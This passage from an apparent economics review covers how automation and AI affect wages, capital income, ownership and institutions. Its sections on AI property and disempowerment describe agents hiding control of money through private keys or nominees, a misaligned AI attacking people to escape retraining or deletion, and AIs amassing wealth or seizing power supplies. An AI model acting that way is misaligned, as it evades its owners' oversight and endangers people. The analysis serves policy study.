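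The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised prices in wholesale markets, where utilities buy power in bulk, by 6.9% nationwide and by 15% in Northern Virginia. Its preferred forecast for 2028 is a 12.3% increase nationwide. Roughly half of the extra money generators receive is a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. Suppose a plant produces power for $30 and used to sell it for $50. If data centres push demand up until a more expensive plant has to run, the price might rise to $55. The cheaper plant then collects another $5 for the same power, and its owner keeps that scarcity rent at least until somebody builds more capacity.

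All of this demand still comes from firms that people own. A company buys power for an AI agent because it expects to profit from the agent's work, and the human owners of power plants and grids receive the higher payments. The evidence so far therefore concerns a transfer from some people to others, and a household that owns shares in both kinds of company could gain more than it loses. Electricity prices would rise in the same way if AI agents were buying power for their own purposes, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from prices alone.

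## Wages and property income when machines do most work

Most people could lose income to automation even if no AI agent ever diverted resources or held property. If machines remain tools, every rent goes to a worker or a human owner. The human share then stays at 100%, but the labour share can fall close to zero. How well people live depends on what their work still earns and how much of the capital they own.

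### Automation and capital growth

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured as the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes little computing power, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises over time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when no tasks are left above it.

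The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, output is

Y = 0.5 / (F²/K + (1 − F)²),

where F is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the capital stock and the supply of labour is 1. They start with K at 4.6 and F at 0.608, which gives workers about two thirds of output. The table keeps capital at 4.6 and changes only the fraction of tasks that machines can do.

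| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wages | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| 61% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 2.17 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

Automation raises output by using plentiful capital where labour was scarce, which tends to raise wages. It also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which tends to lower wages. With this much capital, the second effect outweighs the first once machines do about 58% of tasks. When machines could do more than 82% of tasks, there is too little capital for them to do all of those tasks, so people do some of them too. A unit of labour then earns the same as a unit of capital, 0.5.

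If machines take over 70% of tasks, the wage falls from 1.40 to 1.17, but if the capital stock also doubles, the wage rises to 2.19. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The long-run result depends on whether people ever run out of tasks that only they can do. Suppose they never do, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With these parameters, capital grows by up to 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2% a year. Wage growth is fastest, at 18%, when machines take over 9% a year. Above that rate, capital grows too slowly to keep pace with automation, and wages grow by only 6% a year when machines take over 15%. If machines take over more than 18% a year, wages fall to 0.5 and stay there. The parameters are illustrative,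 so the order of these cases matters more than the percentages.

If machines become able to do every task, wages fall to 0.5 however much people save. In a scenario where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up with automation.

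A society could keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything. Fixed factors such as land, covered in the previous section, worsen the outlook for wages.

### When computing power can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy in which computing power keeps growing and can, in principle, do any job. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering food are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, because the fixed number of workers would otherwise limit growth.

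Once machines do most work, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose a machine needs 5 units of computing power to do a worker's job, and each unit could produce 2 units of output elsewhere. The worker earns 10 units of output. Supplementary jobs that people still do pay less than the cost of automating them, since firms would otherwise automate them.

This ties wages to the cost of replacing people, while output grows with computing power. If the economy has 100 such workers and 500 units of computing power, output is 2,000 and workers receive half of it. With 49,500 units, output is 100,000 and workers receive 1%. Each worker earns 10 in both cases, but the labour share approaches zero as computing power grows.

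Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI. If a hundredth of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they could produce a hundredth of the old output. If they earned less than that in the economy with AI, the move would raise total output, but a competitive economy already allocates workers so that no move can raise it. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI firms want.

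Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo's proof compares full automation with no automation at all, while workers today start from partial automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.5 under either no automation or full automation, but 1.40 at the partly automated starting point. Restrepo's result holds in that economy, yet workers lose almost two thirds of their pay in moving from partial to full automation.

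The path to AGI also affects which workers lose pay and how suddenly. If computing power is the limiting factor, total wages rise steadily, although pay for a particular skill may dip for a while. If AI capability is the limiting factor, firms automate each job as soon as they can. Workers who do the last bottleneck task may earn a large premium, but they lose it the day a machine can do the task.

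### Whether saving keeps up

Both models assume that capital or computing power keeps growing. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household owns everything and saves more when the return on capital rises. In a real economy, automation may shift income from people who save to people who spend.

*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, finds that automation can leave everyone worse off in the long run for this reason. *Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), uses a related model with two generations. The mechanism is clearest when the young work and save half their wages, while the old own the capital and spend everything they have.

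Suppose ordinary production pays 60% of its output to labour and 40% to capital, and capital lasts one generation. With 30 units of capital, output is 100. Then someone invents robots that turn each unit of capital into 2 units of output without labour. About half the capital moves to robots, and wages fall because workers have less equipment.

| | Capital | Output | Wages | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
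| Before robots | 30 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| First generation with robots | 30 | 106 | 46 | 60 |
| Later generations | 23 | 92 | 46 | 46 |

The first owners gain 20. The young earn 14 less and save 7 less, so the next generation inherits a smaller capital stock and output drops below its original level. A transfer of 14 from old to young would prevent this. The young would again have 60 and save 30, output would stay at 106, and the old would have 46, up from their original 40. Sachs and colleagues likewise find that redistribution between generations can benefit everyone.

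The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning argue in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019) that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that it raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. If a new machine lowers firms' costs while the return that investors require stays the same, firms compete for workers and bid up wages until the cost saving is gone. Some workers can still lose if firms no longer want their skills.

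The pessimists and optimists therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about saving. Caselli and Manning assume that investors supply as much capital as firms want at roughly the same return as before. In Benzell and colleagues' model, saving falls when wages fall, so capital becomes scarce just when firms could use more of it.

In Korinek and Suh's formula, if the return on capital stays at its starting level of 16%, the wage rises from 1.40 to 2.03 when machines do 70% of tasks, and to about 12 when they do 90%. Keeping the return at that level requires the capital stock to grow to 1.8 times its original size in the first case and 17 times in the second. When machines do 100% of tasks, firms no longer need workers and the wage falls to 0.5.

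Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, criticises task-based models for leaving out the harm to later generations. This is a fair criticism of models with a single household, but the harm depends on who saves. If the main owners of AI firms reinvest most of their profits, as they seem to be doing now, a shift of income towards them could raise investment.

### Why mediocre machines may be worse

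AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers should hope for machines that are far better than people at the jobs they take over. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. Harvesting machines made corn so cheap that most of what shoppers pay now goes to transport, processing and shops, which still need many workers. A machine only slightly better than a farm worker would have replaced the worker without making food much cheaper.

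Sachs and colleagues similarly find that, with some parameter values, small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run, while large ones make them better off.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) presents a model in which automating junior jobs reduces long-run output when the cost savings are small. Junior jobs teach people the skills they need for senior ones. If machines take over junior work, people earn less early in their careers and more later, so careers that require long experience become less attractive. Fewer people pursue them, and the economy ends up with fewer experienced workers. The transition is Pareto efficient in the model, so a government could not undo the change without making somebody worse off.

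In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), the effect on pay depends on which machine abilities improve. Each problem has two parts, and solving it requires enough knowledge of both. People help machines with problems the machines cannot solve alone. Because machines are plentiful, each earns only what it could produce by itself, and people receive all the extra value from working together.

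In medical care, for example, the two parts are diagnosis and communication with the patient. Suppose the difficulty of each part is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A person can handle diagnoses up to a difficulty of 0.5 and communication up to 0.8, and helping with one problem takes half their time.

| AI's level in diagnosis | AI's level in communication | Solved by AI alone | Solved with help | Machines per person | Pay per person |
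|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% | 40% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 72% | 3.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 72% | 4.3 | 0.78 |

Pay falls at first because the AI learns to solve problems that a person could already help it with. Pay rises when the AI becomes better than people at diagnosis, because together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. The last row shows that higher productivity need not help workers. One person now supports more machines and more patients get treated, but the person adds less to each case. Ide and Talamàs prove that if AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually, total labour income falls before it can rise.

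The recovery is not guaranteed. AI may stop improving while pay is still low, or each person may become able to support so many machines that machines run short. In a shortage, machine owners could demand part of the value that comes from people and machines working together, and pay would drop suddenly.

### The layoff trap

Automation can also go too far even when no machine is misaligned. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

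Suppose seven firms pay workers a wage of 1 per task, and AI does the same task for 0.30. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The firm responsible loses only a seventh of that, or 0.05. The cost of fitting AI into each further task rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a firm automates more of them.

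Each firm automates until this cost reaches 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would account for the full loss of sales and stop at 35%. Automation would then add 0.061 to profit per job, compared with 0.016 when each firm decides alone. Workers' income per original job would be 0.76 instead of 0.55. Firms and workers would both be better off at 35%, but each firm does best by automating 65% of tasks, whatever the others do.

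A firm with no rivals would stop automating at 35%, so more competition makes the problem worse. A basic income or a tax on profits changes how much money firms and workers have, but not whether the next layoff is profitable. A tax of 0.30 per automated task would bring automation down to 35%, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose.

Owners also spend money, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this narrows the gap. If owners in the example spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. The gap would close only if owners spent all their profits there.

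But when owners spend their profits on other goods or invest them in data centres, the money becomes somebody else's income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because laid-off workers spend less on everything. That follows only if the owners' extra spending and investment do not make up for what workers stop spending. They may not during a recession, when savings can sit idle, but the model does not show that the shortfall would last.

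The quantity of goods also does not fall in the basic model. A task yields one unit of output whether a worker or a machine does it, so weaker demand only lowers prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count profits and wages in money and leave out what customers gain from those lower prices. The trap therefore better supports the claim that firms in one industry may automate too much for their own good than the claim that total output will fall.

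### When the only employer replaces its workers

*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) presents a model in which output falls. One firm is the economy's only seller and only employer, with a fixed capital stock of 50 units. It can combine this capital with labour or use it for automation, which needs no workers. People will not work for a wage below 2.

At first, the firm employs about 20 units of labour, produces about 95 units of output and pays about 44 in wages. As AI improves, nothing changes until a unit of automated capital produces slightly more than 1 unit of output. The firm then starts to move capital away from its workers. By the time a unit of automated capital produces about 1.13 units, the firm employs nobody and its output is about 57. Output has fallen by 39 and wages by 44, so the firm's profit rises by 5 while the economy shrinks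 by about 40%. Output returns to its original level only when a unit of automated capital produces about 1.9 units.

Competing firms would stop hiring at the same point as in Barkan's model, although Barkan presents the lack of competition as the model's distinctive feature. Once automation passes 1.13, a unit of labour adds less than 2 to output, because the capital it needs would produce more without it. With Barkan's parameters, output in a competitive market would fall from about 103 to 57, mainly because the capital stock is fixed and people stop working below a certain wage.

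The harm depends on why people refuse to work for less than 2. If they have another source of income and prefer free time, the economy loses output but people gain leisure. If 2 is the least a person can live on, the same outcome is a disaster. Barkan allows for both interpretations and points out that a basic income cannot replace the missing output. More capital could replace it, but the model leaves out investment.

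### Who owns the machines

Even when output rises, how much most people gain or lose depends on who owns the capital. The next table compares incomes in Korinek and Suh's economy at the starting point and under full automation, again with capital held at 4.6. Average income at the start equals 100. Everyone has the same amount of capital under equal ownership, while under concentrated ownership the richest tenth own 80% of it and everyone else shares the rest. The last two rows add a 40% tax on capital income, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone.

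| Ownership and group | Wages | Capital income after tax | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, before: everyone | 66 | 34 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal, after: everyone | 23 | 108 | 0 | 131 |
| Concentrated, before: lower nine tenths | 66 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
| Concentrated, before: richest tenth | 66 | 275 | 0 | 340 |
| Concentrated, after: lower nine tenths | 23 | 24 | 0 | 47 |
| Concentrated, after: richest tenth | 23 | 861 | 0 | 885 |
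| Concentrated, after, with tax: lower nine tenths | 23 | 14 | 43 | 81 |
| Concentrated, after, with tax: richest tenth | 23 | 517 | 43 | 583 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Average human income rises by 31% whether ownership is equal or concentrated. Everyone gains if ownership is equal, but if it is concentrated and there is no tax, the poorest 90% lose about a third of their income while the richest 10% more than double theirs. A tax of about 31% would be enough to return the poorest 90% to their original income of 73, assuming that the tax, like a tax on rents, does not discourage investment.

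If machines owned the 80% instead of the richest tenth, most people would still have 47. But average human income would fall from 100 to 45, and the human share from 100% to 34%.

In practice, capital would not stay fixed for long. If it grew by 18% a year, as in the model's long run, and the bottom 90% of people kept their 20% share, their income would return to 73 within five years. The income of a person with no capital would stay at 23. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI firms could become politically powerful enough to change how income is divided, so people who depend on transfers would also need enough political power to keep them.

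## Who may own, and whether people keep their claims

People receive dividends and transfers only while the law recognises their claims and somebody enforces them. AI agents might acquire competing claims of their own. Governments might also lose interest in enforcing the claims of people whose work and taxes they no longer need.

### How an AI could keep income

An AI agent keeps income if it can decide how to spend the money and its owner can't take the money back. The most direct way to give an agent this control is legal personality, the status that lets an entity own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Companies have this status, so it doesn't depend on having a mind.

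An agent without legal personality could control a company that has it. Suppose a company's director signs an agreement to carry out every decision of its trading agent, including how to spend the profits. The company would own the money, but the agent would control it. The shareholders could still dismiss the director and replace the agent, so the arrangement lasts only if they stop overseeing the company or are themselves companies run by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. A trust could serve the same purpose if its human trustee had to spend the money on computing power for an agent.

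An AI agent could also control digital assets without a company. Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency account's private key, a secret number, can spend what is in the account. If an agent holds the only copy of the key, a court can rule that the money belongs to the agent's owner but can't move it. The agent still has to run on somebody's computer, though, and if someone switches that computer off, nobody can spend the money.

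A human nominee could also hold money in their own name and spend it as the agent asks. The agent couldn't sue a nominee who kept the money, so it would have to pay the nominee enough to make keeping the job worth more than stealing. If a nominee holds $100,000 and earns $2,000 a month for following instructions, stealing the money is worth 50 months of fees. A nominee who expects the job to last ten years would probably stay honest.

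### What the law allows

Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under current law, AI systems have no rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them. The owner may copy, alter or delete the system and take whatever it earns. Anyone who makes a deal with the system can refuse to pay without penalty.

Several US states have barred AI systems from legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI systems as legal persons, and Fox News reports that it also applies to land, plants and bodies of water. These laws change little today, but they stop judges from extending rights to AI case by case.

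Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI is a man-made tool and deserves no more rights than a hammer. At the end of June 2026, The Regulatory Review listed further bills as pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Most of these legislatures normally finish their regular sessions by early summer, so some of the bills may have lapsed.

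The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further than existing laws. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to BeInCrypto, it would also bar an AI from serving as a company officer, director or manager and from independently holding or controlling property. Missouri's bill contains similar limits on corporate roles and ownership. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* showed committee hearings on the Ohio bill in late 2025 but no vote by March 2026. The bill lapses unless legislators pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

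A ban on AI personhood only prevents an agent from owning property in its own name. The agent could still control assets through a private key or a loyal nominee, without any recognition from a court. Ohio's restriction on control would also cover an agent that runs a company through a human director, but somebody would have to discover that the director was only passing on the agent's decisions.

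### The case for letting AIs own property

To protect people, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs with roughly human-level abilities the right to own property, make contracts and sue over harm. They think these rights would work for any AI that responds to incentives, so Maynard's objection that AI is a mere tool doesn't address their argument.

The argument starts with a game in which people and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack the other. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, since it yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 or 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack, although each would get three times as much if neither did. Current law makes this worse, because an AI with the wrong goals can expect its owner to retrain or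 delete it, so it has little to lose by attacking.

Promising not to delete the AI is not a reliable solution. Suppose people exploit an AI that doesn't resist, but give it part of the proceeds. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. A split can satisfy both conditions if exploitation brings in 5,000, but not if it brings in 3,999. People could also withdraw the promise later, and an AI that expects this will attack anyway.

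Salib and Goldstein think trade is more promising because it creates new value. In their example, each exchange under an enforceable contract gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. A contract not to fight would be useless because there might be no court left to enforce it after a fight, but courts can enforce small contracts for computing power or vaccine designs. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate what it earned.

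The calculation leaves out discounting, the lower weight that people and perhaps AIs give to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only require more exchanges. With their numbers, that is true only if each side discounts by less than 0.06% per exchange. At 1% per exchange, even an endless series is worth only 300 today, far less than the prize of 5,000. If both sides discount by 4% a year, trade must bring each of them more than 200 a year to outweigh that prize, which takes at least 67 exchanges a year. Peace therefore depends on how large the yearly gains from trade are compared with what a winner could seize.

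Even large gains do not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would signal peaceful intentions and build trust. They cite evidence that religious conflict is lower in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings concern people with similar abilities and needs, so they are weak evidence about AI.

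The gains from trade could also run out. An AI short of computer chips has a reason to hire people, who don't need chips to live. But people do use energy, so an AI short of energy has no such reason, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do best to seize the power supply. Chips and generating equipment are both scarce now, so it is unclear which shortage future AIs would face.

If AIs could own property, an AI with savings could pay up front for a job, so it would lose the rent that comes from limited liability. But an AI that could legally work for others would have a real outside option, so its owner could no longer take everything it earned.

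### Whether AI wealth would have a limit

The main objection to letting AIs own property is that they could accumulate the resources they need to overpower people. An AI could also save far more of its income than a person, since it has no family to support and doesn't need to retire. If AIs began with 5% of all wealth and reinvested enough for it to grow by 10% a year, while people's wealth grew by 3%, AIs would own half of all wealth after about 45 years.

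| Years | People's wealth | AIs' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 45 | 359 | 364 | 50% |
| 90 | 1,359 | 26,565 | 5% |

People end up 14 times richer and own a twentieth of everything. They could still be in trouble if the AIs used their own wealth to buy up land or political influence.

Salib and Goldstein reply that whether an AI could win a war matters less than whether it would gain from fighting one. If a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40%. Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. They argue that even a very powerful AI could prefer peace, because war would still risk some of its resources and its time would be too valuable to spend on work that people could do.

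The same reasoning implies that people's share could shrink without a war. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, they can expect 72% from fighting, so they will keep the peace only if people accept less than 28%. People may accept as little as 8%. Trade could therefore prevent a catastrophe but leave people with only a small part of the economy.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Courts could, for example, stop recognising an AI's property if the AI used its wealth to become more dangerous to people. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, to improve their own abilities or to keep their activities private. Copies could soon outnumber people, and privacy would make it harder to judge how strong the AIs were. They are undecided about giving AIs the vote, since foreign companies and non-citizens already own property without full political rights.

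None of these limits stops an AI from reinvesting, so the wealth in the table could still keep growing. A yearly tax of about 6.4% on AI wealth would cut its growth to 3% and hold the shares steady, even before people received the revenue. The tax would require a government that can find the wealth and is still willing to tax it.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their claims even if no AI ever owned anything or sought power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. They stress that nothing guarantees this.

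People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on human soldiers can't treat the population those soldiers come from too harshly. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced more responsive government to this kind of dependence. They think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because we have never seen a society without it.

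Kulveit and colleagues argue that when AI does the work, strikes lose their force, governments get tax revenue from AI companies, and automated police and weapons carry out orders that a person might refuse. They expect governments and companies to replace people with AI anyway, because those that keep people in charge would fall behind their rivals.

This step is the most open to dispute. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Pensioners vote, and younger people support this spending partly because they expect to retire. A population that no longer worked might protect its income in the same way. But pensioners live in societies that still need workers and soldiers, so their example doesn't show how long voting rights would last without that need.

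AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes to protect its sales, and an AI system could run such a campaign more cheaply and tailor it to each voter.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems in one institution would spread to others, since companies can use their profits to influence laws that raise those profits further. Attempts to fix one institution may overload another. For example, if a government replaces lost wages with transfers, people come to depend on a government that is ceasing to rely on them.

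They conclude that people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment resembles a fall in people's share of output, while absolute disempowerment resembles a fall in the amount they receive.

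The case for relative disempowerment is stronger than the case for absolute disempowerment, because after enough growth even a small share of output would preserve people's old standard of living. A government would have to be hostile or very indifferent to refuse them that share, though it could also fail to notice that rising land and energy prices had made a fixed allowance too small.

### The comparison with oil-rich states

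Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, whose governments depend more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on taxes from citizens. Such a government can ignore most citizens and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Oil states vary widely. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens generous benefits but little power to remove their rulers. Much of the population of Equatorial Guinea has remained poor despite its oil. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has stayed one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. These examples suggest that the institutions in place when the money arrives make a large difference, though a few cases can't settle the matter, and political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy.

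The Gulf states are also some evidence against the idea that institutions serve only those whose work they need. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait, yet citizens receive most of the benefits, and citizenship has protected incomes there better than labour has.

In another respect, the comparison may be too reassuring. Every oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, so a ruler who lost their support could fall. A government with reliable AI officials and weapons would not face that threat. Norway's experience is most relevant to democracies that settle how to share AI income while their governments still depend on people.

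### Whether owners and voters can keep control

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI companies have human shareholders, who can collect the profits and replace the managers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. For example, the English landed aristocracy was strong before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, so the example shows only that one group of owners can lose out to another. If AI agents took the entrepreneurs' place, people as a whole would lose power in the same way.

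Passive owners may also have weaker protection than working ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that governments rarely tax foreign companies into irrelevance because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. But a government that seized a retired person's shares would lose no labor. It might frighten off future investors, but that matters less if AI companies can fund their own growth.

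Voters could instead use the law to tax or restrict AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue but matter less as politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Aligned AI might counter this by helping citizens read bills, spot harmful changes and organise. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that would speak for people's interests.

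But they deny that aligning each AI system with its user would be enough. A company's aligned AI will lobby for the company, and a government's will help the government stay in power. If companies and governments have better systems than ordinary citizens, alignment could strengthen those already powerful. Loyal agents can also serve a group badly, as the experiments with shared resources showed. Aligned AI would therefore help people most if they still had enough votes and wealth to direct it.

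### What each remedy reaches

The remedies differ in which income they can collect or protect.

| Remedy | Income it reaches | Income it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on land and other fixed factors | Scarcity rents, whoever owns the asset | Profits that don't come from a scarce asset |
| Tax on AI capital | Output that would otherwise go into more machines | What AI agents spend on their own goals before tax |
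| Broad ownership of AI companies | Company profits, including monopoly and innovation rents | Profits of companies outside the scheme |
| Limits on AI ownership | Income that AIs would hold in their own names | Income they control through others, and human owners' gains |

A tax on land and other fixed factors doesn't reduce their supply, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax them heavily. In the earlier energy example, a price rise from 1 to 4 cut people's purchases from 50 units to 12.5 and raised sellers' revenue by 300. If supply is fixed and costs have not changed, the whole increase is scarcity rent. A government could tax away half of that rent and give people the 150, which would let them buy 50 units again. The price would stay at 4 because it depends on how much a unit is worth to machine owners.

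A government can also collect a land tax without knowing who really owns the land. If nobody pays, it can take the land, even if the registered owner is a nominee for an AI. Owners could still disguise land rent as a return on their buildings. The main harm comes from taxing something whose supply only looks fixed. Known deposits of rare earths are limited, for example, but a heavy tax would discourage companies from searching for more.

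**AI capital.** While people still do most of the spending, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption, including on AI services that people buy. These taxes bring in little if most output goes into machines. A tax on AI capital would then be necessary, although it would slow growth. If an AI entity starts the year with capital of 100 and has 120 left after production and spending on its own goals, a 4% tax gives people 4.8 to consume, and this amount grows by about 15% a year. An 11% tax gives them 13.2, growing by only about 7% a year. The higher tax gives people more for the first 14 years and less after that.

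The 4% rate comes from Korinek and Lockwood's basic model, and the 11% rate from a variant in which people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time. In the basic model, a higher tax doesn't change the fraction that the entity spends on its own goals. A real AI might respond to the tax by spending more on those goals, since the tax doesn't apply to that spending.

Corporate income tax could be a starting point, but companies can currently deduct depreciation and interest, so much of the normal return on their investments goes untaxed. They could also move their data centres abroad. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable companies and argues that this needs international coordination. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly postpone taxes on computing hardware and robots until AI entities absorb much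 of the economy's output, because before then such taxes would mainly discourage useful investment.

**Broad ownership.** A government could buy shares in AI companies through a public fund or give each person a stake. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood see such schemes as insurance, since they pay most if AI profits soar just as wages fall. But share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so the fund earns more than a normal return only if AI profits exceed those expectations.

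Shareholders can also wait a long time for cash. If an AI company earns 100, reinvests 90 and pays out the rest, a fund with a 20% stake receives 2. The fund also owns 20% of what was reinvested, but the company may keep reinvesting for decades. The public could lose some or all of its claim if managers issue new shares to dilute its stake, companies abandon voluntary promises, or a government raids the fund. Giving people their own shares would make them less dependent on the government, but some would sell too early.

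O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, would go beyond shared ownership, treat AI as a commons and cap resource use. A cap on data centres' electricity would limit machine absorption even if nobody knew what the machines were doing, but it would also prevent some uses of AI that benefit people.

**Limits on AI ownership** would keep legal title in human hands but would not determine which humans benefit. They would change nothing in Ely and Szentes's model economy, where people already own everything and the machines make only more machines. If Salib and Goldstein are right, limits would also remove an AI's reason to prefer trade to conflict.

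Kulveit and colleagues support restrictions on AI ownership and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more a company gains by evading it through nominees or foreign subsidiaries. Countries that gave up the most output to keep people in control could also lose influence to countries that gave up less.

None of the four remedies works against diversion if the agent uses up the resources before they become rent, profit or property. A public fund that owned every AI company would still have to check what its agents were doing.

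## What the evidence shows about human income and wellbeing

This section uses data to check whether people have lost income to machines, as the models in the earlier sections show they could. In the United States, workers' share of income reached a record low in 2026, while their pay after inflation changed little. So far there is no sign that the share workers lost went to machines.

### Labour share, pay and consumption

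US workers received 52.7% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation.

The rise in pay is too small to count as a trend. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that real hourly pay in the second quarter was 0.1% lower than a year before, and it later lowered its estimate of that quarter's pay growth. The Bureau also revised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter, raising it from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%.

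International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. This share is lower than the Bureau's because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work and compares pay with all income in the economy, including rents on housing.

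The income that did not go to workers went to shareholders, lenders, landlords and governments, or replaced worn-out equipment. No machine had its own claim to any of it, so neither figure is the human share.

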